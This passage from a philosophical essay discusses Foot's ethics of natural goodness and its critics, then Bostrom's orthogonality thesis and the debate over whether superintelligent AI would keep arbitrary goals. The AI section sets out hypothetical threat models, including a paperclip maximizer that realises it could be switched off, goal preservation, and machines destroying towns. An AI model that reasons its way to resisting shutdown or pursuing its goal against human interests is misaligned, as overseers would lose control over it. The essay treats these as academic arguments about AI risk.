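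Another reading of Foot gives human need a smaller role and grounds the objectivity of morality in the nature of human practical reason, which is a capacity to recognise certain considerations as reasons. Foot would then not have to derive a reason for the individual from a fact about what the species needs. But the wolf can still raise a version of his question by asking what shows that his own reason is a capacity of that sort and not just a skill at getting food.

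### A standard for reasoning

John Hacker-Wright and Micah Lott, two of Foot's defenders, accept that people can step back from their nature and question it, but deny that this frees them from it. If a wolf that could reason asked why he should hunt, he would be using a wolf's power of reasoning, and he could use it well or badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lott holds that nature is normative for our reasoning but not directly for our actions. On this view, a woman deciding whether to keep a promise doesn't need to consult facts about her species, but she is reasoning badly for a human being if she gives the promise no weight.

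Critics such as Matthias Haase object that this standard would still come to reason from outside, as one more fact about an animal. Hlobil and Nieswandt don't see why it shouldn't. A schoolgirl can draw a sound inference in algebra without being able to prove that it is valid or explain why. We might even know without experience that a way of reasoning is good, yet need experience to find out what makes it good. They mention Sinan Dogramaci's theory that certain logical inferences are good because of the benefits we get from praising people who make them. They don't believe this theory, but they think nobody could refute it just by pointing out that we can do logic without consulting experience.

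Hlobil and Nieswandt also reject a comparison with duelling. A duellist whose opponent has fired can ask whether the rules that tell him to fire back are worth following, and he may conclude that duelling is stupid. The comparison suggests that we can ask the same about the standards of human reasoning. They answer that people choose to duel, whereas nobody chooses to follow the standards of reasoning. A duellist can stop and think about whether to fire, but there is nothing comparable we could do if we stopped thinking.

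This shows that the wolf is subject to some standard, but not which one. Suppose one rational wolf says that good reasoning gives weight to the pack, and another says that it gives weight only to one's own hunger. Both can appeal to Carroll's puzzle equally, since neither owes us an endless series of further reasons. Hlobil and Nieswandt admit that the argument reaches a stalemate if an opponent insists that reason has a standard independent of any life form, but they say that he begs the question against Foot. He does, but Foot would also beg the question if she used her own standard to show that he is wrong.

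Logic is also an awkward model for a standard that varies between species. If all deer run from wolves and this animal is a deer, then this animal runs from wolves, whoever is doing the thinking. One can reply that all thinkers have beliefs about the same world, while what they should do depends on the lives they lead. This is plausible about how much to eat or sleep. But people who think that the same principles of reason apply to everyone can explain such differences too. A diabetic has a reason to refuse a second slice of cake, and his sister may not, although both have the same reason to look after their health. So even if creatures with different needs should do different things, it doesn't follow that they are under different standards of reasoning.

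Facts about human nature can still guide us, and Hlobil and Nieswandt think moral theory should take account of what we learn about people's emotional and social needs. In the 1940s, for example, many British hospitals let parents visit a sick child for only a few hours a week, because the child cried when they left. In 1952 James Robertson filmed what a hospital stay without her parents did to a two-year-old, and hospitals gradually changed their rules. What the nurses learned about children's needs gave them a reason to act differently, but they already cared whether children suffered. Hlobil and Nieswandt accept that we couldn't pick out flourishing people to study unless we already knew something about good reasons. They say we learn this from our upbringing, but the wolf has begun to question his own upbringing.

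Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, argues that nobody can yet give a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature, so Foot's theory can't yet tell us how to settle moral disputes. People who agree that human nature sets the standard could therefore still disagree about what it requires. Schwartz would keep Foot's foundation but add a process of inquiry that allows for how little we know.

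### Knowing one's own kind

Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, suggests that the wolf is wrong about how he knows about wolves. Thompson starts with a case where all our knowledge does come from outside. A naturalist on a reef finds a tiny jellyfish with stunted tentacles and too many mouths, and takes it for a deformed cross jelly. After finding many more like it, she realises that she has discovered a new species, the umbrella jelly, and that her first specimen was normal. She learned this, and everything else she knows about umbrella jellies, by observing them.

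We know some things about ourselves without observation. If I get up from the kitchen table to put the camera away upstairs, I know what I am doing before I have taken a step, when there is almost nothing to observe. I also know without observation that I am hungry. Thompson thinks that nothing can be hungry or act intentionally unless it belongs to a kind of creature with those capacities, so I can learn something about my kind by reflecting on my own case. A Martian could discover the same facts only by watching us.

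Thompson suggests that moral knowledge might be like this. When someone thinks "I promised, so I have to go", her thought is knowledge, from the inside, of what a human being has reason to do, rather than an application of a zoologist's report about human beings. Thinking in this way is also part of how human beings live. If this is right, McDowell's wolf is wrong to treat "wolves hunt together" as a report about animals he happens to resemble. His knowledge of good reasoning in wolves would consist of his own judgements about what to do.

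The lazy wolf has such judgements too, including the judgement that hunting is foolish. Thompson admits that we can work out which practical thoughts are sound in a human being only by using practical judgements we got from our upbringing. He adds that Callicles, who argues in Plato's *Gorgias* that justice is a shackle on stronger natures, could accept this account of what moral judgements are about. Callicles would still say that a just person is like a bonsai tree, admired by the people who stunted it. He and Thompson would then be arguing about which ways of bringing up a child do damage, and the theory of life forms can't settle that. Thompson claims only to have made an opening for Foot's view, "however narrow it may be".

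Ometto doubts that even this works. My thought that I am taking the camera upstairs helps make it true, because without a thought like that I would not be taking it there intentionally. But Ometto can't see how someone's commitment to a general way of acting, such as keeping promises, could similarly consist in knowledge of the human life form. People kept promises long before I was born. If I stopped keeping mine tomorrow, I would be unreliable, but it would still be true that human beings keep promises.

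### Cruelty and cheating that work

Some critics doubt that Foot's standard of natural goodness favours virtue. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate much sooner. If we ask what part this plays in the lives of lions, as Foot does with the peacock's tail, a male who spares the cubs looks defective. That need not trouble us about lions, but in "Natural Goodness and Natural Evil" (2006), Joseph Millum argued that judgements about the function of a trait need backing from evolutionary biology, and that evolution is unlikely to have made human beings as virtuous as possible. Perhaps hatred of strangers helped our ancestors to survive. A man who was kind to strangers would then look defective, just as the lion who spares the cubs does.

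Chrisoula Andreou's "Getting on in a Varied World" (2006) raises the possibility that a species can get on with a mixture of types, as bluegill sunfish do. Large male bluegills build nests and guard the eggs, while some small males build no nest and dart into other males' nests to fertilise what they can. The small males are a normal kind of bluegill, not failed guards. If human communities can get on with plenty of honest people and a few cheats, perhaps cheats are a normal kind of human being.

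Foot's defenders think these objections depend on misreading her as judging human choices by survival and reproduction, a reading the Stanford Encyclopedia connects with Andreou. Foot thought people could have good reason to remain childless, so on her view a cruel practice isn't good just because it leaves more descendants.

This answers the lion example, but it is the reply Scott Woodcock would expect from Foot. In "Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel" (2006), he argued that her standard either permits objectionable conduct or avoids doing so by relying on unstated moral judgements from elsewhere. We rely on such a judgement, rather than a count of descendants, when we say that hating strangers is no part of a good human life.

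Her defenders can admit this. Lott thinks that for Foot, ethics is autonomous, meaning that we can't reduce it to any subject outside ethics, and that her view is even compatible with irreducible facts about what we ought to do. Moosavi reads her differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Moosavi thinks Foot is distinctive in treating human beings as part of the biological order, so that a sound moral judgement tracks what it is to be good as a certain kind of living thing and not some separate realm of values. On either account, Woodcock is right that Foot relies on moral judgements from early on. This is fatal if she wanted to derive morality from facts that a cheat would accept, but not if she wanted to explain what sort of facts moral judgements are about, because that explanation can rely on some of those judgements from the start.

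The sunfish are a more lasting problem for Foot's comparison with animals. She suggests that living off the efforts of others is a defect in a wolf or a bee, and invites us to say the same of a human cheat. But the small sunfish also live off the efforts of others, and there is nothing wrong with them. Foot could better explain what is wrong with cheating by pointing to the people who are cheated. A carpenter whose tools have been stolen needs them, however many thieves her town can support.

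### Whether species have natures

William FitzPatrick argued in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that the functions biologists study don't serve the good of the animal. The standard example in this debate is the bull elephant seal, whose enormous bulk helps him win fights over females. The fights leave him badly scarred, and he sometimes crushes pups as he charges across the beach. Natural selection favoured that bulk because large males passed on more of their genes, regardless of how it affected the welfare of seals. Jay Odenbaugh (2017) and Tim Lewens (2020) have also questioned whether Foot's idea of a species fits modern biology, which studies populations that vary and change.

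Moosavi notes that Foot's followers call themselves naturalists but hardly ever consult biology. Hacker-Wright and Lott replied to the biological critics that evolutionary biology presupposes the same idea of an organism that they and Foot rely on. *Are life forms real?* (Lockhart and Lott 2024) sets out the argument in detail. To recognise something as alive, we have to recognise it as doing something that living things do, such as digesting or reproducing. As with Thompson's dividing bacterium, we can't tell which of these it is doing without some idea of what kind of creature it is, so biologists need such an idea as much as anyone else.

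This is a good reply in the case of the seals. What a bull does with his size is a separate question from why seals became so large. A biologist has to know that the animals on the beach are fighting and mating, not just colliding, before she can explain why large bulls left more descendants.

Lewens asks a harder question about what makes one description of a life form true and a competing one false. In Thompson's example, an umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and nearly all of them die. Why should we say that the egg develops into a polyp, the next stage of the jellyfish's life, when fish eat most of the eggs?

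Lockhart and Lott distinguish four ways to understand Lewens's challenge and argue that Foot's side can meet it on all of them. They treat a natural history as an account of processes that have stages and a goal and can be interrupted. When we ask what happens next in such a process, we are asking for its next stage, not for what usually happens. This seems right about the eggs, since a hungry fish interrupts an egg's development, whereas hatching doesn't interrupt anything. It is less helpful with people. If a boy grows up to be a cheat, we can say that something went wrong on his way to becoming honest, or that he turned into one of the things boys turn into. We can't decide between these descriptions by looking for an interruption, because people who disagree about cheating will disagree about whether there was one.

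Lewens (2020) also offers an alternative in *Species Natures*. He agrees that we presuppose life forms when we think about living things but denies that they are real. He compares his position to Kant's, and Lockhart and Lott call it Kantian projectivism. If he is right, "this man's injustice is a defect" may describe only how we must see the man, not anything wrong with him. Thompson, however, holds that thinking is something living creatures do, and that nothing could think unless it had a life form. Someone who accepts this can't suppose that our minds invented all life forms, since without life forms there would have been no minds to invent them.

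Even if life forms are real, we still don't know that justice belongs to ours. Lockhart and Lott say that the normativity they defend, which covers redwoods and capuchin monkeys, implies nothing by itself about what people ought to do. Jordan's *The Metaethics of Virtue Ethics* (2026), which his publisher describes as the first book-length account of this framework, has one part on what a moral judgement is and another on whether we have reason to be moral, before it turns to the critics. He is right to separate those two questions, because most of Foot's critics in this debate could accept her answer to the first and still ask the second.

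### Reasonable Martians

If human nature sets the standard for human reasoning, other rational creatures may have other standards. Thompson welcomes this result. He points out that a hare that moved like a tortoise would be lame, though there is nothing wrong with the tortoise. He says we have no idea what good eyesight would be in a Martian, or what would count as a reason for one to act. Foot thought Thrasymachus was wrong to say that injustice is to a human being's advantage. Thompson thinks she should allow that Thrasymachus may be right about Martians. They might form objective judgements and act on them, as we do, and still lead lives in which justice has no place.

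Both traditional positions are more ambitious. Kant thought that the moral law binds every rational being. Hume's modern followers think that any agent's reasons depend on what that agent wants. Thompson objects that both sides claim to know the principles of sound reasoning for humans and Martians alike, when the only practical reasoning we know from the inside is our own.

Suppose a Martian finds a farmer asleep in her barn and steals her tools. The farmer's need for them would give any human thief a reason to leave them alone, but it may give the Martian none. We could still lock the barn, chase him and call him a menace, but we might not be able to say that he had reasoned badly. A human who stole from the Martian would be in a different position, because Foot's view allows the needs of other creatures to give us reasons. A person who enjoys hurting dogs, for example, seems to have a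 defective will. The human life form determines how we should reason, and reasoning well may include caring about other kinds of creatures.

Many people will find it hard to excuse the Martian. A Kantian will say that if he fully understands that the farmer will be ruined, he has a reason to put the tools back, regardless of his anatomy.

The same worry arises about creatures much like us. Hlobil and Nieswandt consider a species they call human*, which resembles ours and might have evolved in its place, but has a different standard of reasoning. It is a matter of luck that we evolved and they didn't. Hlobil and Nieswandt deny that this makes our reasons arbitrary, because each of us is essentially human and so could not have been under any other standard. Similarly, an owl really does need to see in the dark, even though its ancestors might have taken to hunting by day. But the farm boy who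 refused to join the SS gave up his life on the strength of a human need, which an owl never has to do for its need to see in the dark. He might have been disturbed to hear that a very similar creature in his place would have had no reason to refuse.

Thompson even thinks that "twin humans", creatures exactly like us who evolved separately on another planet, would have a different life form from ours. If one of them moved in next door, borrowed a ladder and promised to return it on Friday, we would expect it back on Friday and blame her if she kept it, without first looking into her ancestry. Thompson could reply that we infer from her resemblance to us that her kind has the same standards. It is at least as natural to say that she has a reason to return the ladder because she knows what a promise is and lives, as we do, among people who have to rely on one another. If so, the standard comes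 from a way of living rather than from her species. Foot's followers would then have to explain why it binds a human being who manages to live without relying on anyone, or one who, like Hume's knave, relies on everyone else but sees no reason to be reliable himself.

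## Goals and intelligence in artificial agents, 2012–2026

Thompson's Martian may have no reason to be just, but it is still a living creature with needs. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers agents that may have no such needs. He expects that an intelligent alien would care about things like food, injury and its offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Rawls's grass-counter was a rare exception among humans, but Bostrom thinks a machine with a goal like his would be easier to build than one with human values.

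### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at every point. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

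Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A paperclip-making machine is intelligent in this sense if it can work out where to find steel, how to run a factory and how the factory's neighbours will react. The same skills would be just as useful to a machine whose goal was to cure malaria.

The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply we could easily give a machine whatever goal we liked. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also gives the thesis a modest reading, on which training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. It doesn't follow that the goals of intelligent machines will be random, because a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being likely.

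The orthogonality thesis would be easier to defend if the Humean theory of motivation were true. If beliefs never motivate without a desire, a machine could learn that paperclips are worthless and go on making them. But Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A machine might believe that it is wrong to melt down hospital beds for wire, and have some inclination to stop, but have a much stronger standing desire for paperclips. It might be arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or it might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers events towards a goal.

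Bostrom offers these as possibilities. Someone who thinks, like McDowell, that seeing clearly what is right silences opposing considerations will doubt that the first machine could still want paperclips. The second possibility is harder to rule out, because it requires only that a machine could plan very well and still miss something.

### Why Bostrom does not speak of rationality

Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" because some philosophers mean more by "rationality" than he needs. His example is Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no view on whether this man is irrational, and claims only that he could be excellent at prediction and planning. He also argues that even if there were moral facts that moved everyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without the ability to understand them.

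Foot died in 2010 and Anscombe in 2001, so neither could have discussed Bostrom's thesis, and any verdict on it drawn from their work is an inference. The inference is simple if the question is what there is reason to want. On Foot's later view, a man who wants to torment others for its own sake has a defect in his practical reason, but Bostrom could reply that this defect need not make him any worse at planning. Bostrom wants to know what a machine would do, and showing that its goal was irrational would not make it less powerful.

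Bostrom doesn't have to answer Quinn's question about why anyone should admire rationality, since he never says intelligence is admirable. For the same reason, his thesis doesn't help Hume's followers against Foot. It would still be true if every strange goal were irrational, as long as irrational agents could be good at getting what they wanted.

### What someone who denies the thesis must claim

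In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, setting aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

In theory, a rational agent seems able to pursue any goal. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, chooses the actions that maximize its expected reward. We can attach that reward to anything we can measure without changing how AIXI chooses. No computer could run AIXI itself, and even its computable variants would need enormous resources.

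Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis for agents that could exist in our world must believe there is some goal, G, that no efficient real-world system could have. Neither training nor evolution could then produce such a system, and a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. Armstrong adds that the denial also implies that no society could pursue G effectively itself, because we can think of a society as an agent too. If G is to bury Belgium in paperclips, for example, it is hard to believe that a determined rich country could not manage it.

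As Armstrong says, these claims all follow from the first, so they show how strong the denial is but are not separate arguments against it. In the example of the society, the engineers might bury Belgium for the pay and care nothing about paperclips, so G would be nobody's final desire. Armstrong can answer that a machine could be organised in the same way, with parts that serve a goal none of them has.

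His argument from oracles is more persuasive. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of our decisions. If we connect one to a much simpler machine with goal G, the simple machine can query the oracle about which of its options would best achieve G, and take that one. Together, the two machines make a superintelligent agent with goal G. If no such agent is possible, then either nobody can build an oracle or an oracle must stop working when somebody uses its answers for the wrong purpose. A critic who replies that the oracle would recognize our purpose and refuse to answer is assuming that it has aims of its own, and would have to explain why nobody could build one without them.

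Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that none of them could have goals from certain large categories. He thinks his arguments make convergence very unlikely but work less well against incompleteness. A limit like Anscombe's would be a form of incompleteness, since it would exclude a bare craving for mud but leave agents free to want many different things.

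### One kind of intelligence or two?

Many people who fear artificial intelligence rely on Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the argument these people make. It combines Bostrom's thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and concludes that such an AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if we interpret them charitably, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. In the premise about superintelligence, it means general intelligence, like ours but greater, which includes an ability to reflect on goals. In Bostrom's thesis, it means only instrumental intelligence, an ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

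Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that using the instrumental sense of intelligence in both premises does not rescue the argument, because a machine with only this kind of intelligence would not be dangerous in the way the argument requires. They point out that a chess program knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to step back from the game and realise, for example, that it could not win if somebody turned it off. Human players can step back too. An adult playing a small child may see that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon say it seems arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think about the off switch but never come to think that some things matter more than winning.

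An important difference between the two thoughts is that any player who wants to win can use the one about the off switch, whereas the adult lets the child win because he already cares about the child. Häggström (2021) makes a similar reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A machine could consider switching from making paperclips to protecting ecosystems, but it would need a standard to decide which goal is better, and its standard is the number of paperclips. It would usually find that keeping its goal leads to more of them.

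Häggström allows that a machine might change its final goal in unusual cases. He imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the other machine will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer then rewrites its final goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

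Müller and Cannon point out that human beings reflect on their goals and change them. But we usually have other desires to judge a goal by. For example, a man who gives up gambling when he sees what it is doing to his daughter already loved her. A machine with a single goal would have no other desire to judge it by. To show that the machine would still change its goal, Müller and Cannon would need something like the conversion that McDowell described in his reply to Williams.

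Häggström goes too far when he says that a superintelligent Go player would reject as false the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. He reasons that to this player "negative utility" means winning fewer games. But a player that understood English would know that people mean something else when they call murder bad. It could agree that murder is bad, as people use the word, and still play on. That is enough for Häggström's argument, unless nobody can understand that murder is bad without caring about it. He admits that moral realism leaves some questions about the argument unsettled.

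Müller and Cannon discuss moral insight without motivation, but reasonably say that anyone who relies on it must show that it is possible. Hume's Nero might be an example. Müller and Cannon also accept that a merely instrumental machine could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. So even if they are right about the two senses of "intelligence", we still have reason to worry about what such machines are for.

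*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts Bostrom's thesis and treats wisdom, which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, as separate from intelligence and as something designers must provide for. Foot equated wisdom with practical rationality. She would probably have said that a machine without wisdom was not practically rational at all, however well it planned, though she and Bostrom could still agree about everything the machine would do.

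### Learning what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the practical problem that programmers could not write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves it unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap in use. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn a goal as complicated as human happiness. Petersen thinks that learning a final goal means reasoning about it, and that this reasoning could lead the machine to ethics.

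Hume's view seems to imply that a machine cannot learn a new final goal. We learn by correcting our mistakes, which requires a standard. If a machine corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal. If it has no such standard, its goal has changed but it has not learned anything. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which is too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks a machine could make a vague goal more precise, as Williams's planner of an entertaining evening does, by finding the version that best fits its beliefs and other aims.

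In one proposal that Bostrom discusses, a machine weights many possible goals by how likely each is to be the right one. Suppose it puts the chance that only usable paperclips count at 70 per cent, and the chance that flimsy ones count too at 30 per cent. It can make either one million usable clips or two million flimsy ones. The usable clips score one million, because they count either way. The flimsy ones score 0.3 × 2 million, or 600,000, so the machine makes usable clips.

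Petersen then argues that coherence would extend the machine's concern to others. An agent with a long project has to rely on its future self to continue it. Because software can copy itself, a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that carried on its work. It would also see that its designers had aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its descendants at its own. It would therefore try to find out why they wanted paperclips, and would realise that they wanted something to hold paper together. Because the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the machine would eventually have to reconcile everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

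The backward step is the weakest part of this argument. A woman may know that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm, yet feel no obligation to farm. Petersen can reply that she has already settled what she wants, whereas the machine is still working it out. But the machine will consult its designers only if its way of learning makes their intentions relevant. Engineers could build it to find out what they meant, and that may be a very good way to build it, but another team could build a machine that learns what a tyrant wants.

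Petersen concedes that an agent could, like Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, seek to maximise the world's suffering. Bostrom claims only that such agents are possible, so this concession is enough for his argument. Petersen also admits that a machine might not have to learn a very simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

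### Would a very intelligent machine discover moral truths?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they are correct, a very intelligent machine might discover what is right and act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares this with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result from a correct proof. It argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objectively correct values whether or not its designers want it to.

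Much depends on what "genuine moral agent" means. If it means an agent that responds to moral truths, the conclusion follows easily, but we can't tell from a machine's intelligence whether it is one. Realists can reply that a machine intelligent enough to learn calculus and history could surely learn ethics too. They are probably right that it could learn a great deal. A machine that wanted to manipulate people would need to know what they consider wrong.

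A man can follow a proof about prime numbers without taking any interest in them, and Hume thought a man could likewise understand virtue without being moved by it. Realists who expect an intelligent machine to act well therefore need the further claim that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth will be moved by it. But then they can no longer assume that skill at calculus and history is enough to fully grasp moral truths. A machine might know all about people's misery and still fail to see something, as McDowell had to say of the cruel host. This seems to be the best answer to the realists, and it does not require denying that there are moral truths.

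A different objection is that intelligence without values is an abstraction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and that the paperclip scenario is therefore highly unrealistic. Its emphasis on need would have appealed to Foot. But Bostrom had already allowed that evolved creatures would tend to share some of our concerns. Refuting him would require showing that nothing could become intelligent without needs like an organism's, and facts about organisms alone cannot show this.

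### Could anything want only paperclips?

If some ends were impossible to ascribe to any agent, Bostrom's thesis would have to exclude them. Anscombe would ask what the paperclip machine sees in paperclips, and if there was no answer, she would doubt that it wanted them. Armstrong's test is much easier to pass. He says, somewhat informally, that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals.

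Anscombe called trying to get the primitive sign of wanting, and Armstrong in effect treats it as all there is to wanting. His test is too generous, because a marble would pass it by coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever we let go of it. We could also require the agent to find new ways to its goal when we block the old ones. A good paperclip machine would pass, and so might Quinn's man who turns on radios, but neither would have told us what it found desirable about the result.

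Lewis's principles would probably allow us to ascribe to a machine a final desire for paperclips. If it turned cars, railings and filing cabinets into paperclips and found a way round every obstacle, that desire would fit its behaviour very well. We might instead interpret it as believing that paperclips prevent earthquakes. A person's life story would help us choose between such interpretations, but the machine has not lived a life like ours, so its designers' records of what they rewarded might be better evidence. A presumption that no one has a basic craving for mud could be sound for people but have little force for machines.

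Davidson's limit is stricter, because it requires both true beliefs and a love of the good. The paperclip machine would need to be right about steel, electricity and human behaviour to succeed, but it would not love the good by our standards, so a strict follower of Davidson might refuse to count it as an agent. Petersen tentatively suggests another limit, that an agent's goal may depend partly on the means available to it. Anything with as many means as a superintelligence would then have to have a complicated goal, though that goal could be as horrible as a simple one.

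Even if Anscombe or Davidson is right, the limit on intelligible desire may matter less than it seems to. Bostrom's third way of defending his thesis allows for a system without anything like our beliefs and desires. Such a system might still turn its surroundings into paperclips, whether or not we say that it wants them. The limit would be reassuring only if someone showed that a system we can't interpret as wanting a result also can't pursue it flexibly and intelligently, which Anscombe was not trying to do.

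The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* questions whether rational agents have final goals. Its example is a mathematician who tries to do excellent mathematics. Good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, and the essay argues that dividing her work into means and ends would be artificial. Similarly, someone who cares about kindness tries to promote it kindly, so a machine that threatened people until they were kind to one another would not care about kindness in this sense. This describes much of what people do attractively, and it may be a good model for building machines. It does not refute Bostrom, however, since the essay accepts that agents who maximise a goal may also be a natural kind of agent.

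On Foot's view of 1958–59, a machine that says everybody has a duty to make paperclips is not expressing a moral view unless the duty has some connection with human good or harm. The machine could still pursue paperclips, so this limit is also compatible with Bostrom's thesis. But it raises a difficulty for Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), which discusses when we should say that an AI has an ethics of its own. Lu requires moral reasoning, an intention to do what is right, and an ability to revise one's moral principles when they conflict.

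Lu argued in early 2026 that the language models of the time did not meet these conditions, because they produced apparent moral judgements by predicting the next piece of text. This argument is not decisive, since a system might predict text by reasoning about what it means. But even if a later system clearly worked out, followed and revised its own principles, we would still have to ask what made them moral principles and not rules about clasping hands. Foot's test gives an answer, though a test that mentions only human good and harm might be too narrow for a machine, as it seemed to be for the man who cared about the coral reef.

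### A system without a life form

Foot's later account barely applies to the paperclip machine. Schwartz explains that natural goodness belongs only to living organisms and to their parts, characteristics and operations. A machine that is not alive, unlike Thompson's Martian, has no life form to supply a standard of good reasoning. It therefore seems that such a machine would have no natural defect even if it destroyed the whole hospital, although the nurse who cheats one old man does have one.

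We could still judge the machine by its purpose, as we judge a knife. If its makers wanted to supply offices with paperclips, a machine that destroys the offices is a bad one. But this standard would not give the machine a reason to stop, just as it gives a blunt knife no reason to be sharp.

Some artificial agents might be closer to us than that. Bostrom mentions that a human brain might be copied into a computer, and that the copy might inherit the person's motives. Suppose that such a copy remembers promising a friend to look after her son. Thompson would presumably not count the copy as human, since he excludes even our exact twins from another planet. Yet it is hard to believe that the copy would have no reason to keep the promise. If it does have a reason, that reason probably comes from taking part in a life in which people depend on promises, as it seemed to for the twin who borrowed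 a ladder. A machine that had never taken part in such a life might understand promises well enough to exploit them, but Foot would need another argument to show that it had any reason to keep one.

Foot's account applies straightforwardly to the people who build these machines. An engineer who knows that his machine may ruin a town has a reason not to switch it on, even if he cares only about being the first to build one. If he gives the danger no weight, she can say that his will is defective.
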